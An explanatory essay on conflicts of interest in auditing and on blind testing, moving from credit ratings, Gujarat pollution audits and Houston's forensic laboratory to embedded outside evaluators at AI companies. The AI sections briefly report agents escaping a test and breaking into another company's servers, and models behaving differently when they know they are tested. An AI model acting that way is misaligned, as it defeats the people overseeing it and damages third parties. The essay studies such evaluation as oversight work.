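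A reputation for strictness can win a reviewer clients. A company that wants investors to believe its accounts, for example, may pay extra for an auditor known to be strict. But that reputation only helps with clients who need to convince someone who can tell strict reviewers from lenient ones. A factory that needs a certificate only to satisfy the law will probably want the cheapest one.

### Credit ratings before 2008

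A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription, but in the 1970s the main agencies began charging the companies that issued the debt. In the 2000s, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. A few large banks sold many of these securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its next deal to another. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating, triple-A, in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash.

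The agencies also had bad models and underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the downgrades alone don't prove that fees biased the ratings. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite are better evidence. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so people at the agency seem to have known more than its ratings reflected. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency that issuers paid with one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

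In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings up front. This made it harder for a bank to withhold the fee if it disliked the rating. But the banks still chose the agency, so agencies still had a reason to please them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, in western India, has about 5% of the country's people, 19% of its registered manufacturing output and three of its five most polluted rivers. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants, and in 1996 the state's High Court set up private audits for those most likely to pollute. Each of these plants hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the Board.

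The court had anticipated conflicts of interest. Members of an audit team needed science or engineering degrees, and the team needed a new certificate from the Board every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Before the experiment, plants, auditors and the Board all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable despite these rules. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors had probably skipped some measurements. The Board gave the reports only a cursory look, and companies went to court to argue that the scheme should end because the Board didn't follow up on them.

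Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. The 240 plants in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things in 2009 and 2010:

1. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to use.
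2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report contained.
3. They arranged back-checks, in which staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Everyone knew about the 20%, but the back-checkers arrived unannounced.
4. In the second year, they also paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

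If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of being back-checked at least once. A single mismatch doesn't prove much, because pollution changes from day to day and the typical back-check came ten days after the audit. But those changes can't explain why an auditor's readings are nearly always lower than the back-checks.

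To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided this difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary, and averaged the results across pollutants. An auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could therefore still score well, but auditors no longer benefited from understating every pollutant.

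### What the back-checks found

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some control plants without telling the auditors. These checks showed that the auditors had been cheating. Auditors reported that 93% of the control plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but 59% of the back-checks were above it.

Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, but far fewer of the back-checks fell in the same range. If the plants had been cleaning their gases only as much as the law required, the back-checks should have clustered there too. The auditors seem to have chosen figures that would satisfy the Board without looking suspiciously good.

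| Result | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants with assigned auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors in the treatment group still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the back-checkers did, so some false reporting continued.

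Some firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where they didn't have to please a client. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the experiment. When the researchers also took the back-checks into account, the comparison within firms showed a difference in the same direction, but the result was less certain.

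About six months after the last audits, plants in the treatment group also polluted less than those in the control group, by 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit is 30, so the plants had clearly been well above it to begin with.

Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The Board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

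The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to believe the extreme readings, because the plants had records of violations and their other samples were dirty too. Still, the evidence that auditors reported more honestly is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

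Inspecting plants more often seems to have done less. In another part of the experiment, government inspections at some plants rose from about two to four a year (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, 2013). Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

### Four changes tested as one package

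Every plant in the treatment group got all the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A regulator that adopted only the back-checks, or only the central fund, might not get the same results.

Duflo and colleagues explain why the parts probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fees and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor might risk an occasional bad back-check because a reputation for leniency would bring in clients. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too small to pay for the measurements.

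The pollution that treatment auditors reported had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. The control group had no similar jump, so the bonuses may have caused the increase. But every treatment auditor became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

The experiment does show that the older safeguards were not enough. Auditors in the control group were certified and subject to compulsory rotation, but they still falsified nearly a third of their readings. Certification can show that auditors know how to measure pollution, but it doesn't give them a reason to report it accurately. Rotation ends a cosy relationship after three years, but the plant picks the next auditor, and auditors need other plants to hire them. Three former SEC chairmen argued for compulsory rotation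 when Congress was creating the PCAOB. Congress didn't adopt it, and the Gujarat results suggest that rotation alone would have done less than the chairmen hoped.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits worth $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, mainly because cleaner water and air are hard to value. The experiment also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer.

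The details would have to change in other fields. An accountant needs time to learn a large company's books, so assigning a new one every year would waste money and could make audits worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Longer assignments might also suit evaluators who have to learn an AI company's internal systems. A regulator could still choose the reviewer and guarantee the fee for several years, as long as the client couldn't end the contract after a harsh report.

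### Accrediting the accreditors

If back-checkers might collude with auditors, someone needs to check the back-checkers too. Testing laboratories and certifiers have a formal chain of bodies for this purpose.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which tests evidence for the city's police, is accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Its accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), must follow ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for bodies that accredit laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. An accreditor may not sell the kind of testing or certification it accredits, or advise laboratories on how to pass. Whoever assesses a laboratory can't also make the final decision on its accreditation. The accreditor must return regularly, and sometimes watches staff work, which is called witnessing.

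Other accreditors check whether ANAB follows ISO/IEC 17011. In this peer evaluation, a team from several accreditors reads another accreditor's files, interviews its staff and goes along on some of its assessments. Accreditors that pass can join an arrangement in which members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A German importer can then accept a Vietnamese laboratory's safety test of a toy without repeating it.

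Regional groups organise much of this work. APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC* describes the Asia Pacific group as the largest. Two global bodies used to sit above the regional groups, ILAC for laboratories and inspectors and IAF for certifiers. They merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Spain's accreditor, ENAC, dates the decision to merge to October 2019 and the new organisation's legal creation to October 2024. It counts 156 accreditors among the new organisation's first members.

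*Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from the international bureau of weights and measures (BIPM), describes the body formed by merging ILAC and IAF as the single international authority on accreditation. The body's remit includes the companies that supply laboratories with proficiency tests. ILAC and IAF had mostly overseen different kinds of checkers, so the merger probably didn't remove a useful second opinion. But no higher accreditor exists to check the new body's own work.

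Accreditors that evaluate one another have the same reasons to be lenient as the large accounting firms did when they reviewed one another. Accreditors in different countries compete less directly, but that only removes a reason to be harsh. Laboratories also pay their accreditors, so the chain of accreditation still has those being checked paying their checkers.

Adding levels of accreditation also doesn't necessarily make findings more accurate, because the people at each level mainly check whether those below them follow proper procedures. The FBI Laboratory was already accredited when its examiners wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint. Someone assessing the laboratory's accreditor would have been even less likely to check that match.

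### The Education Department and ACICS

Government recognition of accreditors has its own problems. American students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges whose accreditor the US Department of Education recognizes, and the colleges pay the accreditors. One of these accreditors, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), accredited many for-profit colleges, including campuses of Corinthian Colleges.

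State and federal authorities accused Corinthian of misleading students about their job prospects. ACICS continued to accredit Corinthian's campuses until the company collapsed in 2015. The Department did not withdraw recognition from ACICS until December 2016, three months after the closure of ITT Technical Institute, another large chain that ACICS accredited.

ACICS sued, and in March 2018 a federal judge ruled that the Department had failed to consider relevant evidence. The Department, by then under a new administration, temporarily restored recognition while it reviewed the case again, and in November 2018 it decided to continue recognizing ACICS. In 2020, *USA Today* reported that ACICS had accredited a university in South Dakota where its reporters could find no students or teachers. The Department, under another new administration, withdrew recognition again in 2021 and rejected the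 final appeal in August 2022, seven years after Corinthian collapsed.

Some of this delay was reasonable. ACICS was entitled to a fair hearing, and its colleges needed time to find another accreditor so that their students wouldn't lose federal aid. The court ruling also means politics can't fully explain the 2018 reversal. But the Department changed its decision twice as administrations changed, which suggests politics influenced how it read the evidence. Like hospital accreditors, the Department was also reluctant to use its penalty because it was so severe.

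### Declared and blind proficiency tests

Testing people on cases with known answers is a more direct way to find out whether they get things right. Accredited forensic laboratories already have to do this, usually with declared tests. A supplier might send a laboratory two fingerprints from the same finger and ask an analyst whether they match. But the packaging and paperwork look different from ordinary evidence, and because the analyst knows it is a test, she may take extra care or ask a colleague for help.

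In a blind proficiency test, the analyst thinks the case is real. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories missed more real findings and reported more false ones on blind samples than on declared ones.

The Houston laboratory began blind tests in September 2015. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, the laboratory grew out of a notorious failure and operates independently. Its quality division makes the fake cases used in these tests. The division is separate from the testing sections and reports to senior management.

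To create a fake drink-driving case, the division buys blood with a known alcohol level, removes the supplier's label and puts the tubes in an ordinary police kit. It invents a driver with a name, address and licence number, then gets a real case number from the police computer system. Several police officers let the division submit requests in their names. The kit then goes through the normal process, so the test also covers how the laboratory stores evidence and passes it between sections.

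Analysts were good at noticing small differences. Some spotted fake cases because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff started writing more messily or with the other hand. Another noticed that the fingerprints on a crowbar were in places where nobody would normally hold it. A firearms examiner correctly guessed that a gun was part of a test because it "smelled familiar", though she had never examined that gun.

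The Houston laboratory gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who identifies a blind test and explains how. Anyone who guesses wrong pays a dollar. The explanations help the quality staff make better fakes, but Hundl and colleagues say the scheme also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. An analyst who keeps looking for tests may treat an odd-looking real case as a fake one. On the other hand, if any case might be a test, she has a reason to be careful with all of them, whereas hospital staff can relax when the inspectors leave.

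By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 blind cases and the laboratory had completed 901. Analysts had recognised 51 as tests, including 31 of the 284 completed drug cases. In 2018 the laboratory aimed for blind cases to make up about 5% of each section's work. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) reports 4,078 blind cases over ten years and roughly 5,000 hours spent making evidence, or a little over an hour per case. The programme was still submitting cases in March and April 2026, according to the center's *Board Packet 05.08.26* (2026).

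The cost of supplies depends heavily on the type of evidence. These are the approximate figures from Hundl and colleagues for 2018:

| Section | Supplies for blind tests | Declared tests from suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine | $28,901 | $1,765 |
| Drugs | $165 | $3,060 |
| Firearms | $0 | $2,245 |
| DNA and body fluids | $0 | $8,262 |
| Fingerprints | $20 | $6,060 |
| Phones, computers, audio and video | $599 | $6,615 |
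| Other supplies | $334 | Not given |
| Total | about $30,000 | about $28,000 |

Blood tubes account for almost all the spending on blind tests listed in the table. The drugs and most of the guns cost little or nothing because the police would otherwise have destroyed them. The table leaves out wages, which are probably the largest cost. Hundl and colleagues think a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff. A small laboratory might struggle to provide them, but several could share a team.

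### What a clean record means

Hundl and colleagues rate all 901 completed cases as satisfactory. That is an impressive result, but it doesn't rule out mistakes. With no errors in 381 blood and urine cases, the true error rate for such cases is probably below 0.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The firearms section had completed only 25 blind cases, apart from its blind verifications of colleagues' work, so its error rate could have been as high as 11%. Both estimates assume that the tests were as difficult as real cases.

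The word "satisfactory" also covers some failures. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination, and went ahead with the drug analysis. The laboratory added another check to prevent a repeat. Declared tests would probably not have revealed the problem, because they don't go through the normal paperwork.

Inconclusive answers are a bigger problem. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe 51 cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled one out. But of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer, they called 225, or 43%, inconclusive. (Neuman and colleagues give 40%, apparently because they also count items that were unfit for comparison.)

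The examiners called 74% of comparisons inconclusive when the items came from different guns, against 31% when the items came from the same gun. This could hurt an innocent suspect, because examiners would clear his gun only about a quarter of the time.

The laboratory doesn't count an inconclusive answer as an error if the marks are too poor to support a conclusion. That is reasonable for a badly damaged bullet, and the testers had deliberately included hard cases, such as two guns with the same general features. But if inconclusive answers never count against an examiner, she can avoid errors by answering only the easy questions, so a laboratory should report how often its examiners reach a conclusion as well as how often they are right. Two examiners had agreed on every result, so the figures describe the laboratory's whole process rather than one person's skill.

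The people who set blind tests can make mistakes too. In one drug case, Houston's analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that should have been pure cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it. If the staff had simply assumed their sample was pure, they would have wrongly blamed the analyst.

The testers and the analysts also work for the same laboratory, whose managers could quietly ask for easier tests. Outsiders would be more independent, but they would need access to police systems and help from someone inside to keep the tests secret. A sensible compromise would be for an outside body to choose the test cases and keep the answers, while the laboratory's quality staff slip the cases into ordinary work.

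Blind tests and back-checks are useful for different things. A back-check covers real work, so nobody has to make a convincing fake, but the back-checker can be wrong and the thing she measures may have changed. In a blind test, the tester normally knows the right answer, but she can only test the kinds of cases she is able to fake. Blind tests can also catch dishonesty. If an analyst falsifies one case in 50, and 50 of her 1,000 cases are blind tests, there is about a 64% chance that she falsifies at least one of the tests. Colorado's state investigation bureau visited Houston to learn about the programme after allegations of data manipulation, according to the Houston laboratory's board papers.

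### Where the checking can stop

Each checker could need checking too, so the chain has to end with something people have reason to trust without another review.

The chain of reviewers checking reviewers can end at a court, where the judge's pay doesn't depend on who wins and lawyers can question witnesses under oath. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to allow expert evidence. But courts can't produce error rates, and they accepted the FBI's testimony about hairs for decades. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that programmes like Houston's can supply those rates. Courts are better at deciding whether someone followed a fair procedure. In the ACICS case, for example, the judge could rule that the Department had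 ignored evidence without deciding whether the colleges taught their students anything.

Publishing reviewers' work lets many people check it, including people the reviewers would never have chosen. A researcher can compare published credit ratings with later defaults, and a defence lawyer can read how often Houston's examiners reach a conclusion. But somebody has to want to look, and the published material has to be detailed enough to show mistakes, unlike a certificate that only confirms a pass.

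Measured outcomes are usually the strongest end point, because they don't depend on the reviewer's opinion. A borrower repays a loan or doesn't, and a DNA test can show that a hair came from a dog. But someone still has to measure them. In Gujarat, most of the pollution samples in the final survey came from the same agencies that had done the back-checks, so a fault in their sampling could have affected both. It would be safer for different people to measure at least some of the outcomes.

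Outcomes can also come too late. Investors learned that the triple-A ratings were wrong only after they had lost money, and a regulator should not wait for a meltdown to learn whether a reactor's inspectors were competent. For dangers like these, the regulator may have to rely on smaller, earlier signs, such as equipment faults, and on blind tests where a case can be faked safely.

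## Outside reviewers at AI companies

A few small organisations do much of the outside checking of the most advanced AI models, at the companies' invitation. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. Until recently, METR mostly tested models around the time of their release, with whatever access the company allowed.

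This began to change in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let embedded evaluators work inside them, with access to systems and records that the public can't see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). By late November both companies had made agreements with outside evaluators, on very different terms.

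### What the law requires

Most of the rules and promises about AI audits don't yet force a developer to have one.

| Rule or promise | What it does | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Yes |
| California's AB 1405 | Makes AI auditors register and stay independent | Yes, for auditors, from 2029 |
| California's SB 813 | Lets auditors apply for state approval | No |
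| Illinois's law | Requires an annual audit | Yes, from 2028 |
| California experts' recommendations | Would require independent testing | No |
| The federal FRONTIER Act | Would require testing nationally | No, it is still a bill |
| White House Accord | Commits six companies to outside assessments | No |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. His office calls them the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell or carry out an audit of whether an AI company's controls comply with state law without registering first. The legal news site Mondaq describes three rules on independence:

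- Auditors may not have a financial, business or other interest that could reasonably impair their objectivity.
- They may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- They may not assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under review at the audited company in the past 12 months.

An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and face action by the state's attorney general. But the 12-month rule covers only people who move from a developer to an auditor. The PCAOB employees who allegedly leaked inspection plans to KPMG were moving from the inspector to the firm it inspected. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for moves in both directions.

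Under SB 813, an auditor that shows expertise in AI risks can become an independent verification organization, California's term for a private body that the state approves to assess AI. It must then report each year on its methods and funding. No developer has to hire one, but if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a court can treat its having been audited as relevant, though not conclusive. Developers may therefore buy audits for legal protection. They would want a reputable auditor, but also a lenient one, because a critical report could help the plaintiff.

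On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish its conditions for approving these organizations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two different dates for the opening of the auditors' registry, 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027.

California will check the auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Illinois will do roughly the opposite, requiring an annual audit from 2028 but doing little to test whether the auditor is competent. If developers must buy audits and nearly anyone may sell them, the cheapest and least demanding auditors will probably get much of the business.

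Newsom's order also brought together four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The recommendations the state released on 18 November go much further than the September laws, according to Random Length News. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. In an emergency, it could order a company to shut down a model. It could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

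In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte supports the FRONTIER Act, and Democrat Ted Lieu has called for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The only national commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

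People who want more outside review disagree about how much legal requirements would help. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test models mainly to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that companies tend to do the minimum when they test only because the law says so. Both worries are plausible, and hospitals have shown signs of each problem. But under a good law, even a company that does the minimum has to keep testing when the results become awkward, when it could otherwise stop.

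### Whose standard the reviewer applies

At the moment, reviewers measure a company mostly against its own promises. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53: companies have most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government gets powers to verify their claims.

The weakness of judging developers against their own promises is that a vague promise is hard to break. Suppose one developer promises "appropriate" testing for dangerous behaviour, and another promises that outsiders will test every new model for two weeks before the developer's own staff can use it. The second promise is better, but it is also the only one that a reviewer could clearly show had been broken. Hospitals can't protect themselves with vague promises, because their accreditors write the standards.

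A standard written by the state could fall behind the technology, which changes quickly. OpenAI points out in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. An agent may work for hours and use other software, so a law that specified chatbot tests would already be out of date. The state could instead specify what a developer has to demonstrate, such as that its agents stay inside their test environment, and let reviewers choose how to check.

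The closest thing to hospital accreditation is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certifier reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and checks records to see whether the company follows them. For example, the certifier might ask who is responsible for assessing a new model's risks, and whether that person recorded an assessment before the last release. Certifiers normally return each year.

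Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006 from 2025, covers the certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI. Accreditors such as ANAB can then check these certifiers the way they check certifiers in other industries.

Nobody in this chain has to find out how a model behaves. The standard requires a company to assess and manage its risks, but sets no limit on how often a model may deceive its users or how much information about making weapons it may contain. A company that sells a spelling checker could hold the same certificate as one whose model can hack into a bank.

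Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. In 2026, misconfigured tests led to incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The certifier didn't assess whether a model would stay inside a test, so the incidents don't mean it made a mistake. Customers who treat the certificate as evidence that a model is safe are expecting too much of it.

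### How much reviewers can see

Before the summer of 2026, even a fairly generous arrangement gave outside reviewers little access to the company itself. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got remote access to the finished model and to a version without its usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI answered a questionnaire in writing. METR could learn a lot about the model this way, but it mostly had to rely on OpenAI's account of how staff trained and used it.

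Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with the AI evaluator METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. The arrangement excludes customer data, confidential legal advice and details of the models' architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

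Anthropic compares this to the examiners that banking regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

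If METR can choose a random sample, it doesn't have to read everything, but it needs a very large sample to detect rare misbehaviour. To be 95% sure that an agent does something dangerous in fewer than one of every 10,000 tasks, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 random tasks and find nothing wrong. Six people can't read that many records, so they will have to search them with software or concentrate on the riskiest work.

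The bank comparison is also generous to Anthropic in another way. Banking regulators send examiners under the law, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

OpenAI signed its agreements with four organisations a month later, on 16 November. Their tasks are much narrower. Alignment here means that a model does what its developers intend.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Scale and limits |
|---|---|---|
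| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for success | It sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | About six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for 2027 |
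| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These reviewers will still see material that was previously closed to most outsiders. Apollo can examine training data and code, and question versions of a model saved partway through training. It will test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't occurred in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A test just before release could miss a habit that the model developed earlier and learned to hide. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo and OpenAI have already found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

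But Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and claims agreed with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, though it has promised not to withhold facts just because they are unfavourable. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is smaller than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

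Interviews are the most controversial part. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that assessors must involve OpenAI's management before they can talk to anyone else. Assessors also can't read Slack, the internal messaging system where staff might mention a problem informally. Her comments appear in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays reporting by the American public radio network NPR.

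Limits like these could easily hide a problem. If the hospital in the gallbladder case had chosen which nurses an outside surgeon could interview, it could have kept her away from the ones on duty that night.

### The promise and the agreements

Critics say OpenAI hasn't given the access Altman promised. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves both the members of some research teams and the staff they interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company was treating auditors like contractors hired for particular tasks.

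Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This seems the most serious gap, because a model could pass every test the assessors run while OpenAI ignored its own rules about when to stop training.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that no industry standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. She also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. ITPro quotes OpenAI's announcement that assessors will see some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, and that more embedded work will follow.

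Starting with a pilot is reasonable, and OpenAI has secrets worth protecting. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise, especially since Anthropic had already given METR much broader access. One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that four organisations with different methods are less likely to all make a mistake that one might make alone. At Anthropic, only METR has the highest level of access so far.

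Access also creates risks, because an evaluator with a company laptop could leak secrets or have them stolen. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts who knows what, which limits the damage one careless or dishonest person could do.

Outside testers can also cause accidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two testing partners' setups had let its models act beyond the boundaries of their tests. To their credit, the partners identified the incidents themselves, but a company still has a legitimate reason to ask whether a reviewer can safely handle a model with its safeguards lowered. According to Mondaq, California's registration rules require auditors to list their accreditations, but a list is much weaker evidence than a test of their skill.

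### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also need employees to feel safe talking to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Two of the three connect their dismissals to outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but that it did not tell him what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked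 intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and promised to go ahead with embedded assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

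In their open letter, the researchers said they had talked to outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They said Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive about it. They also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

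OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to fire someone who leaks secrets, and employers often have good reasons to keep personnel matters private. But even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could discourage other staff from telling evaluators about problems. An employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong may decide it's safest to say as little as possible. Some of Boeing's FAA representatives similarly worried about what would happen if they reported pressure.

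OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing exactly what employees may tell assessors and having someone other than the employees' managers decide whether they broke the rule. Anthropic told its staff they may treat METR's team like colleagues, with a few listed exceptions, which is much easier to follow than an unwritten norm.

### Who chooses and who pays

AI companies still choose their own reviewers, but payment works a little differently than in accounting. METR relies on donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that the payment never depends on the results.

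An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company still needs the company to give it access to its models. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". METR could lose access to the next model if it wrote a harsh report, and without access to advanced models, an evaluator can't do much of its work or keep its best researchers.

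Some reviewers also have other business with the company. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model, and OpenAI will use its platform. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi describes, but Goodfire turned it down. Refusing the offer counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but its work at OpenAI looks more like technical consulting than an audit, which is fine as long as nobody presents it as an independent verdict.

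Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool that funds evaluators. She compares the present system to the credit ratings market before 2008, when sellers of debt could shop around for favorable ratings. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding.

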